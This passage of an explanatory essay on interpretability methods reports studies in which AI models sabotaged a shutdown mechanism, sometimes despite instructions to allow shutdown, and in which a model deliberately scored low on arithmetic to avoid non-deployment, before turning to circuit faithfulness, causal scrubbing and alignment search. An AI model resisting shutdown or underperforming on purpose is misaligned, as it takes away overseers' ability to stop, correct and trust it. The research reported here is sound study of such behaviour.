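Motives can be disputed in the same way. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) describe tests by Palisade Research in which a model solves simple maths problems one at a time. Partway through, a message warns that the computer will shut down when the model requests the next problem. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", o3 sabotaged the mechanism in 7 of 100 runs, codex-mini in 12 and o4-mini in 1, according to TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts*.

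A model might resist shutdown because it values its own survival, because a shutdown would stop it from finishing the maths, or because it can't tell which of two conflicting instructions takes priority. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Rajamanoharan and Nanda (July 2025), tested these explanations by changing the prompt in a similar environment. The table gives the share of 1,000 runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once by requesting the next problem.

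| What the model was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the message appeared | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying with shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and shutdown means that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run under the last three conditions, with 500 runs per model in each condition. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate for that exact prompt is probably below about 0.3%, but it could be much higher for another prompt.

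Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything other than compliance as a failure, including saving work or trying to submit answers early, so the 7% compliance rate does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. This difference probably explains much of why Gemini complied in all of Palisade's runs with the "allow" instruction but in only 84% of the runs here. The stricter measure would overstate how often models sabotage shutdown, but it makes the 100% compliance results more convincing.

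The increase from 84% to 100% also involved more than one change. Gemini had sometimes stopped without requesting another problem because it interpreted this as the way to accept the shutdown. The new prompt therefore included an instruction to keep requesting problems, in addition to the instruction to prioritize shutdown. Some of the improvement may come from correcting this misinterpretation rather than from reducing resistance.

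Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade had meanwhile tested clearer instructions of their own. The strongest of their four prompts said that allowing shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". Resistance fell, but codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47% of runs when told to allow it "even if you have not completed the task".

Besides making the instruction clearer, the researchers had changed the set-up in ways that increased resistance, mainly by moving the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put general instructions. The difference between this 47% and the earlier 12% therefore doesn't show that the clearer instruction made things worse. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's prompts in their own environment, those prompts also worked less well than the ones the two had written themselves.

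Nostalgebraist, a commenter on Palisade's post, suspected that the models were acting as though they were still in training, where they earn rewards for completing tasks. The commenter rewrote the prompt to describe the test as a scored exercise in which, once a shutdown was announced, only the shutdown earned points. Sabotage fell to 0 of 100 runs for o3 and o4-mini and 1 of 100 for codex-mini. The new prompt also explained other parts of the exercise more clearly, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole drop.

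### What each side can claim

Schlatter and colleagues can claim that several OpenAI models disabled a shutdown mechanism despite an explicit instruction to allow it. This matters for safety whatever the motive was. They don't claim to know the motive, and a team member wrote in the comments that a survival drive mostly did not seem like a good explanation.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda can claim that the wording of the instructions has a large effect and that a strong survival drive does not fit the results. A model that valued survival above obedience should have resisted when they told it that a newer model would replace it. They accept that a milder preference for survival remains possible.

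The results don't distinguish as clearly between the other two explanations, that the instructions were unclear and that the model stays on to finish its task. One commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that a model which resists shutdown to finish its maths is doing what AI safety researchers have long predicted. Staying on is useful for almost any goal, so a model could resist shutdown without valuing survival for its own sake. Both explanations predict that a model will comply when it has finished its task, or when someone tells it clearly that shutdown comes first.

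Another commenter proposed giving the model a goal through further training rather than through an instruction, so that it would have no second instruction to weigh against the shutdown notice. If the model still resisted, confusion about which instruction took priority would be a poor explanation. One of the researchers replied that they would expect a model trained this way to resist more strongly.

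The evidence on a mild preference for survival also has a gap. Rajamanoharan and Nanda changed the clarity of the instructions and the threat to the model, but they raised the threat only when the instructions were clear. A crossed design would test every combination. Here the upper right cell is missing, and the other cells show their results for Gemini:

| | Ordinary shutdown | Shutdown and replacement |
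|---|---|---|
| Told to comply, but priority unclear | 84% complied | Not tested |
| Shutdown has clear priority | 100% complied | 100% complied |

If only the unclear priority matters, the missing figure should be close to 84%. If Gemini also has a mild preference for survival that clear instructions override, the figure should be lower, for example 60%. We can't detect such a preference from the bottom row because compliance there is already 100%.

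Schlatter and colleagues ran a test close to the missing one on other models. They warned each model that the computer held its only copy and that the model would "never run again", and resistance rose substantially in every model they tested. This fits a mild preference for survival. But the warning is dramatic and implausible, and they think the models probably recognised it as fiction. A useful control would be an equally dramatic threat to something else, such as the only copy of a stranger's photographs. If resistance rose as much there, the model's own survival would not be the reason.

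BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication, raises the question of whether greater pressure to finish the task, or a different shutdown mechanism, could bring resistance back while the instructions remain clear. Its main results come from models released in 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

### When a behaviour has several causes

Changing one suspected cause at a time can miss a cause when another can produce the same behavior in its place. In *Why Did My Model Do That?* (2026), Singh, Kroiz and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5, an open model, to improve an email to investors. The company's files showed that its main client used the product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. The model disclosed such concerns in the email, or otherwise blew the whistle, in 65% of runs.

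Removing the ethically troubling content lowered this to 35%, and removing several suspected reasons together lowered it to about 3%. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect on its own, but had a noticeable effect after the researchers had removed several of the other reasons. A researcher who had tested only the first case would have ruled out the country as a reason. This resembles the OR arrangement in activation patching, where a component seems unimportant as long as another can replace it.

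A crossed design still depends on each edit changing only what the researcher thinks it changes. Gerson and Aditya, in *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026), studied a test in which a document told DeepSeek R1 that scoring above 50% in arithmetic would prevent its deployment. The model scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, although it could get nearly every question right. Its reasoning suggested that it thought the user wanted a low score. Two sets of edits meant to make the user's wishes clearer lowered the rate to 6.5% and 4.2%. The more effective edits lowered o3's rate from 31.6% to 0%.

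Gerson and Aditya conclude that confusion fully explains the low scores. One set of edits told models to ignore the section about deployment, and the other moved that section to the end of the document with a note saying that models would not see it. Both made the request clearer, but they also made the consequences less prominent, so a model that cared about being deployed might also have stopped underperforming. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need one version that states clearly that the user wants the best possible score but leaves the warning about deployment where it was, and another that moves the warning but leaves the request unclear.

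## Testing a complete explanation of a behaviour

A complete explanation of a behaviour combines many claims: which parts of the network take part, what each one computes, how they connect, and that the remaining parts don't matter. Researchers can have decent evidence for each claim and still be wrong about the whole, for example if the listed parts produce only half of the behaviour. They therefore also test the whole explanation at once, either by running the network with only the proposed parts intact or by checking that changes to the network's intermediate values have the effects the explanation predicts.

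### The circuit for the Mary-and-John task

Wang and colleagues found their circuit in GPT-2 small by working backwards from the output. They used path patching to find the heads that write directly to the logits, then the heads that influence those, and so on back to the names. This gave them 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | At the word after the first "John", record that the word before it was "John" |
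| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal where it is |
| Induction heads | 4 | Send a similar signal by attending to the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At "to", pass the signal on and lower the name movers' attention to "John", the subject (S) |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
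| Backup name movers | 8 | Do the copying when the name movers are missing |

The evidence for these roles is uneven. Wang and colleagues call the attention patterns of three of the seven duplicate-token and induction heads fuzzy, and they skipped some checks on these groups for lack of time. Two of the eight backup heads attend mainly to "John", which doesn't fit the role the table gives them.

To run the circuit by itself, the researchers mean-ablated every head outside it. They took the averages over sentences with the same wording but three unrelated names, so the averages did not contain the information that a name is repeated. They left the MLPs intact, so "the circuit alone" means the 26 heads together with every MLP in the model.

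### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model and C the circuit. Wang and colleagues define three criteria.

*Faithfulness* asks for a small gap between the circuit and the model:

|F(M) − F(C)| = 0.46

The model's own difference is 3.56, so the circuit keeps 87% of it.

This score can be good even if the circuit leaves out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two separate routes to the answer, and either one alone gives a logit difference of 3.5. A circuit with only the first route is perfectly faithful. The researcher can expose the omission by removing the first route from both the circuit and the model. The circuit's logit difference then falls to 0, while the model's stays at 3.5.

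*Completeness* generalises this test. For every set K of components in the circuit, removing K should affect the circuit and the model about equally, so this gap should be small:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

*Minimality* guards against components that do nothing. For every component v in the circuit, there should be some set K such that removing v as well makes a clear difference:

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

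The set K is necessary because a circuit may contain two routes that can each produce the behaviour alone. Removing part of one route then has no effect unless the researcher also removes the other.

The 26 heads form about 67 million possible sets, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. The gaps were small for random sets and for whole groups of heads. But when they searched for the worst set by adding one head at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The circuit therefore fails the completeness criterion as they defined it, and they say it fails the most challenging tests. Every head passed the minimality test, but a head needed an effect of only 1% of the original logit difference, and the researchers could choose the set K that showed it best.

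They also tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backups, the negative name movers or the fuzzy heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but tests with random sets and whole groups of heads quickly showed that it was incomplete. Researchers who reported only faithfulness would have preferred the simpler circuit and missed half of the heads.

### How the score depends on the test

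The figure of 87% also depends on how the researchers ablated the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind such a score:

- the size of the units, such as heads or neurons;
- whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them;
- the replacement value;
- whether to ablate at every token or only at chosen ones;
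- whether to remove the clean signal or restore it;
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

In a retest of the Mary-and-John circuit, ablating connections gave much higher scores than ablating whole heads. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically clear only for whole heads. Ablating at every token also lowered the scores. The explanation by Wang and colleagues specifies connections and token positions, so the version of the test that ablates connections at those positions matches it best. The median score in that version was well over 100%, which means the circuit usually favours the right name more strongly than the full model does.

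Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then calculated the percentage. These invented numbers show what can happen with two prompts:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Second | 0.5 | 1.5 | 300% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2.25 | 100%, or 187.5% if the shares are averaged |

The first method gives the circuit a perfect score even though it matches the model on neither prompt. Miller and colleagues found a similar problem in real data. The middle half of the single-prompt scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. They recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

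The score also depends on the test sentences. It was higher when the repeated name came first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to") than when it came second, as in the running example. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports four circuits that an automatic search found in GPT-2, each from a different kind of sentence. All four scored higher when the repeated name came first, including the one found using only sentences in which that name came second.

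Miller and colleagues argue that the correct circuit may depend on which ablation the researcher chooses. They show this with a tiny transformer with a known program compiled into its weights. The program calculates what proportion of the preceding characters are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection seems unnecessary under resample ablation, which leaves this information in place, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it. An earlier study had tested three automatic search methods that used or approximated resample ablation, but scored them against the zero-ablation circuit, so they appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the resample-ablation circuit, all three found it perfectly.

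For the Mary-and-John task, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the explanation should cover how GPT-2 small comes to output a name at all, and mean ablation if the explanation assumes this and covers only the choice between the names.

A score can also be too high. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) studied sentences that mislead the reader at first. After "After the politician signed the bill", a comma fits the reading in which the politician signed the bill, while "was" fits the reading in which the bill begins a new clause. They built circuits from SAE features in Pythia-70m and measured how strongly each circuit preferred one reading, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the model. The 65-feature circuit for these sentences scored 3.48, while a 155-feature circuit for sentences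 such as "The guitarist knew the song" scored 0.20.

A score of 3.48 is well above the target of 1, which means that the circuit greatly exaggerates the model's preference, probably because it leaves out features that favour the other reading. Hanna and Mueller interpret both scores as signs of missing features, and report that reaching 1 would take many hundreds of them. They therefore don't claim to have found the full mechanism, but they do claim that the model represents both readings at once. Finding influential features for each reading is enough to support that claim.

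### Statistical tests of a circuit

None of these criteria settles how large a gap is acceptable. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) proposes three statistical tests instead:

- *Equivalence.* On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should have the same chance of outperforming each other. If one of them wins too often, the test rejects the claim that they are equivalent.
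- *Independence.* The researcher removes the circuit and runs what is left. If the circuit does all the relevant work, then how well the remainder does on a prompt should be unrelated to how well the full model does. A relationship between the two means that some of the work happens outside the circuit.
- *Minimality.* The researcher removes each connection in the circuit and measures the change. For comparison, they add unnecessary connections to the circuit and measure the effect of removing those. They also correct for the number of connections tested.

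The equivalence test and an average can lead to different conclusions about a circuit. If a circuit's logit difference is 0.05 below the model's on every prompt, its average is almost perfect, but it fails the test because the model scores higher every time. A circuit that is 3 points too high on half of the prompts and 3 points too low on the rest would pass, although it matches the model poorly on every prompt. A researcher should therefore also report the size of the gaps between the circuit and the model.

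*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies the tests to six published circuits. In its experiments, the circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand had the ideal properties, while circuits discovered in trained transformers had them to varying degrees. A circuit for completing Python documentation passed the minimality test. Removing 20% of the connections from two other circuits had little effect, so those circuits included unnecessary connections.

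### Causal scrubbing

A faithful circuit supports a claim about which parts matter, but not about what they compute. If Wang and colleagues had confused the roles of the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, the 87% would have been the same. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a method that also tests these roles. The researcher writes down what each part computes, then replaces each activation with one from another input that should be equivalent if the explanation is right.

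One of its examples is a small network that takes three numbers. According to the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D combines them to answer whether at least one is. Another part, C, is supposed to be irrelevant, as is the third number. The test goes as follows:

1. Pick a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7). The answer for D is "yes".
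2. Pick another input for which D's answer is "yes", such as (8, 0, 4). If the hypothesis is right, D's activation on this input should do equally well.
3. Don't copy D's activation directly, but rebuild it from further swaps. On (8, 0, 4), A's answer is "yes" and B's is "no". Take A from any input whose first number is above 3, such as (4, 9, 1), and B from any input whose second number is 3 or less, such as (7, 2, 5). Take C from any input at all.
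4. Do the same for whatever A and B read. A should need only the first number, so give it the 4 from (4, 9, 1) and take its second and third numbers from a random input. Treat B in the same way, keeping only its second number.
5. Compute the output from this mixture, and measure the loss against the right answer for the reference input.
6. Repeat with many reference inputs and average the results.

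If A also used the third number, step 4 would scramble that number and the loss would rise, even though the hypothesis identifies the right parts of the network. The method can be slow because the work can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

The result is usually a share of the loss recovered:

(shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − normal loss)

The shuffled loss is the model's loss when the right answers are assigned to inputs at random. A share of 100% means the swaps did not raise the loss, and 0% means the scrubbed model's loss is as high as the shuffled loss.

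Redwood Research applied the test to a small transformer that checks whether brackets such as "(()())" are balanced. The first claim was that three heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the sequence starts with "(" and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the third checks that no bracket closes before it has opened. The second claim specified where the first two heads get their information, and the third claim did the same for the remaining head.

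| Claims tested | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| First and second | 88% |
| First and third | 84% |
| All three | 72% |

The score fell as the explanation became more detailed, because each added claim permits more swaps. In the full test, a single run could combine pieces of 51 different inputs. A vague explanation can therefore score higher than a detailed one that is closer to the truth. At the extreme, the claim that "the network computes the answer" permits almost no swaps, so it gets a nearly perfect score.

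The recovery percentage can also make an explanation look better than it is. The normal loss on this task was 0.0003. If the shuffled loss was about 4, a recovery of 88% leaves a loss of about 0.48, which is 1,600 times the normal loss.

The researchers also tested the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model. It recovered only 35% of the loss on text where induction was likely to help. They then allowed the head to match three consecutive tokens instead of one, let more information through from the first layer, and gave special treatment to three first-layer heads. The revised explanation recovered 86%. The low first score is good evidence that the simple account leaves out a lot. The second score is weaker evidence for the revised explanation, because they watched the score while revising. A similar score on text they hadn't used for the revisions would be more convincing.

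### False explanations that causal scrubbing can miss

Redwood Research gives several ways in which a wrong explanation can pass.

The method can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the dataset. For example, if the sequences that start with "(" are exactly those of even length, both properties allow the same swaps.

An explanation can also leave out a component that lowers the right answer's score, as the negative name movers do. Suppose the copying heads add 4 points to the right name's score, an unknown helper adds 1, and a negative head subtracts 1, for a total of 4. If the researcher knows only about the copying heads, scrubbing replaces the other two components' activations with ones from random inputs. Those activations relate to unrelated names, so on average they don't change the right name's score. The average total is still 4, and the explanation recovers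 the full score despite missing two components.

The third way is through reduced noise. Suppose two parts of the network each add noise to the output, and their noise tends to point in the same direction. If the researcher takes the two parts' activations from different random inputs, the noise partly cancels. The scrubbed network then has less noise than the real one, which can make up for damage elsewhere.

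In the last two cases, the explanation omits something that affects the result. Redwood Research suggests letting an opponent add whichever details to the explanation change the score the most. In the example with the helper, the opponent could add the negative head, and the score would drop to 75% of the original 4 points.

Some of the authors later doubted the method's usefulness. One commented that a score of 95% would have suggested a basically correct explanation, but that they didn't really know what much lower scores meant. An explanation with such a score might be partly right or close to useless. Buck Shlegeris, another author, wrote in a review that the team had got "mediocre results" on the Mary-and-John task, and that he no longer expected faithful explanations of any model beyond toy examples. He would prefer to judge interpretability by whether it helps with a practical task.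 Another commenter replied that an explanation of modular addition in a toy model had held up quite well under scrubbing.

This pessimism may be too strong, but the practical advice is sound. If researchers say in advance what an explanation should make possible, such as finding inputs on which the model fails, they don't have to decide whether a score of 72% is good.

### Swapping an intermediate value

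Causal scrubbing mostly swaps in values that should leave the answer unchanged. In an interchange intervention, researchers instead swap in a value that should change the answer, and check whether the new answer is the one the explanation predicts.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher claims that it computes a + b, stores the result in a particular place, and then adds c. For the base input (2, 3, 4), the partial sum is 5 and the output is 9. For the source input (6, 1, 7), the partial sum is 7 and the output is 14. The researcher runs the network on the base input, but replaces the activation in that place with the one from the source input. If the claim is right, the output should be 7 + 4 = 11, which differs from the network's normal output for either input.

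| What the place really holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| Only a | 6 + 3 + 4 = 13 |
| Only b | 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 |
| b + c | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| The final total | 14 |
| Nothing that the output uses | 9 |

This is much more informative than an ablation, which would show only that the output changes. But it requires a well-chosen pair of inputs. With the source (6, 1, 4), "a + b" and "the final total" both predict an output of 11, because c is the same in both inputs. With the source (1, 4, 7), the partial sum is 5 again, so the claim predicts no change, and a place that has no effect on the output would pass the test.

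If every possible swap has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simplified description that remains correct when someone intervenes. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) present this idea as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report how often they do. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) as

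IIA = swaps after which the network gives the predicted output / all swaps tested

According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score requires that all possible interventions on every variable in the algorithm have the same effect in the network. A study that scores 1.00 on 1,000 sampled swaps of one variable shows much less than this, because it tests only some of the interventions on that variable and none on the others.

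An IIA score also needs a baseline. Suppose the output is only "yes" or "no", and the algorithm predicts no change for 60% of the swaps. If the network does the task correctly, an intervention on a part of the network that doesn't affect the output would still score 0.60. The researcher should report accuracy separately for swaps where the algorithm predicts a change.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the two signals from the S-inhibition heads, the repeated name and its position. They patched in the heads' output from sentences where one or both signals differed. The table gives the resulting logit difference, with the value from a simple formula in brackets.

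| Signal about the name | Position unchanged | Position reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.55 (3.30) | −0.99 (−1.32) |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 (2.31) | −1.96 (−2.31) |
| Reversed | 1.77 (1.32) | −3.16 (−3.30) |

The formula is 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, where each signal counts as 1 if unchanged and −1 if reversed, and an unrelated name counts as 0. With both signals reversed, the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary". This is strong evidence that these heads largely control the choice. The formula is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because its two coefficients were fitted to these same six results.

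They also tested the previous step in the chain. Patching the duplicate-token and induction heads with an altered position lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching them with other names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. These earlier heads therefore seem to supply the position but not the name. The S-inhibition heads may read the name directly from the second "John", which they attend to.

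### Searching for the place that holds a variable

To swap a partial sum, researchers have to know where the network stores it, and in early studies they had to guess. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation, because they might test the wrong places and miss a structure that exists. Researchers in those studies also looked for each variable in its own group of neurons, although a network can spread a variable across many neurons that also hold other information.

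In an invented example, a network stores the partial sum S and the number c in two neurons:

first neuron = 0.6S + 0.8c

second neuron = 0.8S − 0.6c

A later layer computes the output as 1.4 times the first neuron plus 0.2 times the second, which always equals S + c. For the base input above, with S = 5 and c = 4, the neurons hold (6.2, 1.6). For the source input, with S = 7 and c = 7, they hold (9.8, 1.4). Swapping only the first neuron gives an output of 14.04, and swapping only the second gives 8.96. Neither is close to 11, so a researcher who swapped one neuron at a time would reject a correct explanation.

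The partial sum lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The base activation has a component of 5 along it, and the source activation has a component of 7. Adding the difference of 2 along this direction changes the base activation to (7.4, 3.2), and the output becomes 1.4 × 7.4 + 0.2 × 3.2 = 11, as predicted.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions automatically:

1. Choose the algorithm, the variable to look for and the layer to search.
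2. Start with a rotation of the layer's activations, and assign some of the rotated dimensions to the variable.
3. Swap those dimensions between pairs of inputs, and compare the network's outputs with the ones that the algorithm predicts.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to bring the two closer together, without changing the network's weights.
5. Measure the IIA on new pairs of inputs.

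In both tasks in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, distributed alignment search (DAS) did at least as well as the best match that a brute-force search found among groups of neurons. In one case, DAS reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%.

The original method requires the researcher to try different numbers of dimensions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version called Boundless DAS that learns the number during the search. This made it practical to apply the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

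Step 5 is essential, because the search trains the rotation to give the predicted outputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* describes DAS as a form of activation patching in a transformed basis, so it inherits the problems of patching. Testing on new pairs of inputs protects against a rotation that merely memorises the training pairs, but not against a direction that works through a dormant path, as the one in GPT-2 small's layer 8 MLP did, because that path is also available on the new pairs. The researcher also needs to search a layer or a network in which the variable shouldn't exist, since a flexible enough search can find a match almost anywhere.

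### Circuits in models trained to be sparse

Complete explanations fail partly because ordinary networks are tangled. Gao and colleagues tried to simplify the network before explaining it. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 weights was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

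They then gave the models 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer, with everything else mean-ablated. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Ablating the circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance.

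The circuit for closing a string with the matching quotation mark has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. Two neurons in an early layer respond to the opening mark. One is active for either kind, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string.

A second circuit led to predictions about new inputs. The model has to close a simple list with one bracket and a nested list with two. The circuit detects each opening bracket and averages these detections over the preceding text, and a later head treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. If this is right, the model should mistake a long nested list for a simple one. For example, two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is less than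 the 0.1 from one bracket in 10 tokens.

The full model did make this mistake on long nested lists. It made the opposite mistake when Gao and colleagues put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a simple list. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on the long lists. These results are better evidence for the explanation than another faithfulness score would be, because the researchers derived the failures from the circuit, and the rival explanation, that the model counts the brackets correctly, predicts neither.

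Even so, Gao and colleagues write that mean ablation is an imperfect measure of faithfulness, and that some variant of causal scrubbing is necessary for full confidence. Their ablations test whether the 12 nodes are enough to close a string, but not whether the second neuron represents only the type of quotation mark. To test that, a researcher could swap the neuron's value between many double-quoted strings and check that nothing changes. They checked their descriptions of individual nodes by patching, but didn't test the whole explanation this way.

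Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers took about a day to interpret each of the three circuits they studied by hand. They don't expect to train frontier models this way. They have begun to link sparse models to existing ordinary ones, and in two early tests, editing a feature in the sparse model shifted the ordinary model's answer in the expected direction.

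### Comparing methods on the same tasks

When every study chooses its own model, task and ablation, nobody can tell whether a higher score reflects a better method. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) covers four tasks and five models, with separate tracks for finding circuits and for finding variables.

In the circuit track, researchers submit circuits of several sizes, or a ranking of all the components. The benchmark plots faithfulness against size and measures the area under the curve, so researchers can't win by choosing one convenient size. In the variable track, researchers submit a place in the network and a way of transforming the activations there. The benchmark then intervenes on the variable and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

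The best methods for finding circuits either estimated each component's effect from gradients or learned which components to keep. DAS was the best method for finding variables. SAE features did no better than neurons, which is disappointing because SAEs are meant to find better units. But the comparison favours DAS, because DAS uses the algorithm's predictions during training, while an SAE is trained without information about which variable the researcher wants.

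*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the same benchmark. Combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions improved the circuits. In the variable track, transformations more flexible than a rotation brought substantial gains. Those gains are harder to interpret, because a more flexible transformation can uncover a variable that the network stores in a complicated way, but it can also do part of the computation itself, and either could raise the benchmark score.

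## When several explanations pass the same tests

A perfect score on a faithfulness or interchange test shows that an explanation fits the network, but another explanation may fit equally well. Identifiability, a term from statistics, is the question of whether the available evidence singles out one explanation. Suppose a researcher fits the formula y = (a + b)x to measurements and finds that a + b is 5. More measurements of x and y can't show whether a is 2 or 4, so only the sum is identifiable.

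Sometimes several explanations of a network pass the same tests because the researcher has too little evidence, as when nobody has yet tested whether a refusal direction tracks hostile tone. In other cases, the explanations are all correct because the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the behaviour, much as the backup heads in GPT-2 small can replace the heads that normally copy the name.

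### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* studies networks so small that researchers can try nearly every candidate explanation. Its main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to do this with simpler logical steps, including these two:

| Inputs A, B | Method 1: A or B | Method 1: not both | Method 2: A but not B | Method 2: B but not A | XOR |
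|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Method 1 outputs 1 if both of its steps give 1, and method 2 outputs 1 if either of its steps does. They describe different intermediate computations in the network. For example, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) give the same intermediate values in method 1 but different ones in method 2.

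The researchers searched for explanations in both of the usual orders. Starting with circuits, they ran every possible part of the network by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logical steps that matched each neuron's activations and found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. Starting with algorithms, they took the two methods in the table and searched for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate values. Both methods reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), in a total of 159 different ways.

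The figure of 45,543 probably overstates the problem. The circuit search did not exclude connections that do nothing, so it can count one mechanism several times. The paper also treats the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, although a network could well run it in both. The perfect scores for both methods are more worrying, because IIA is one of the strictest tests in the field and here it could not distinguish two algorithms.

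As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Training one network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. This is a mild reason for optimism about language models, which use the same weights for many tasks. But the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 valid circuits. The paper accepts that large language models may be different, but argues that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

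### Matching any algorithm to any network

Distributed alignment search looks for an algorithm's variables by rotating a layer's activations, which is a linear operation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map from activations to variables can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network perfectly, under five assumptions:

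- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network does the task correctly.

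An invented example shows why the result holds. Suppose a network adds b and c and then adds a, but a researcher claims that it computes a + b first. If a layer's activations still determine all three inputs, an unrestricted map can recover them and rewrite them as (a + b, a, c). The base input (2, 3, 4) becomes (5, 2, 4), and the source input (6, 1, 7) becomes (7, 6, 7). Swapping in the source's first number gives (7, 2, 4). Running the map in reverse produces the activation for the input (2, 5, 4), on which the network outputs 11. The false claim predicts the same output, since 7 + 4 = 11, even though the map computed a + b and the network did not.

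The theorem requires a network that does the task, but Sutter and colleagues found perfect matches even for networks that can't. They used sentences like the Mary-and-John example and an algorithm that first works out the order of the names. With a sufficiently complex map, untrained Pythia models of every size they tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, reached an IIA of 100%. With a linear map, the largest model's IIA rose during training roughly in line with its ability to do the task, and came close to 100% only at the end.

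Researchers could respond by limiting how complex the map can be. Sutter and colleagues think a linear map may be reasonable if the researcher has reason to expect that the network stores the variable linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow, and researchers never solved this problem for probes either. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task.

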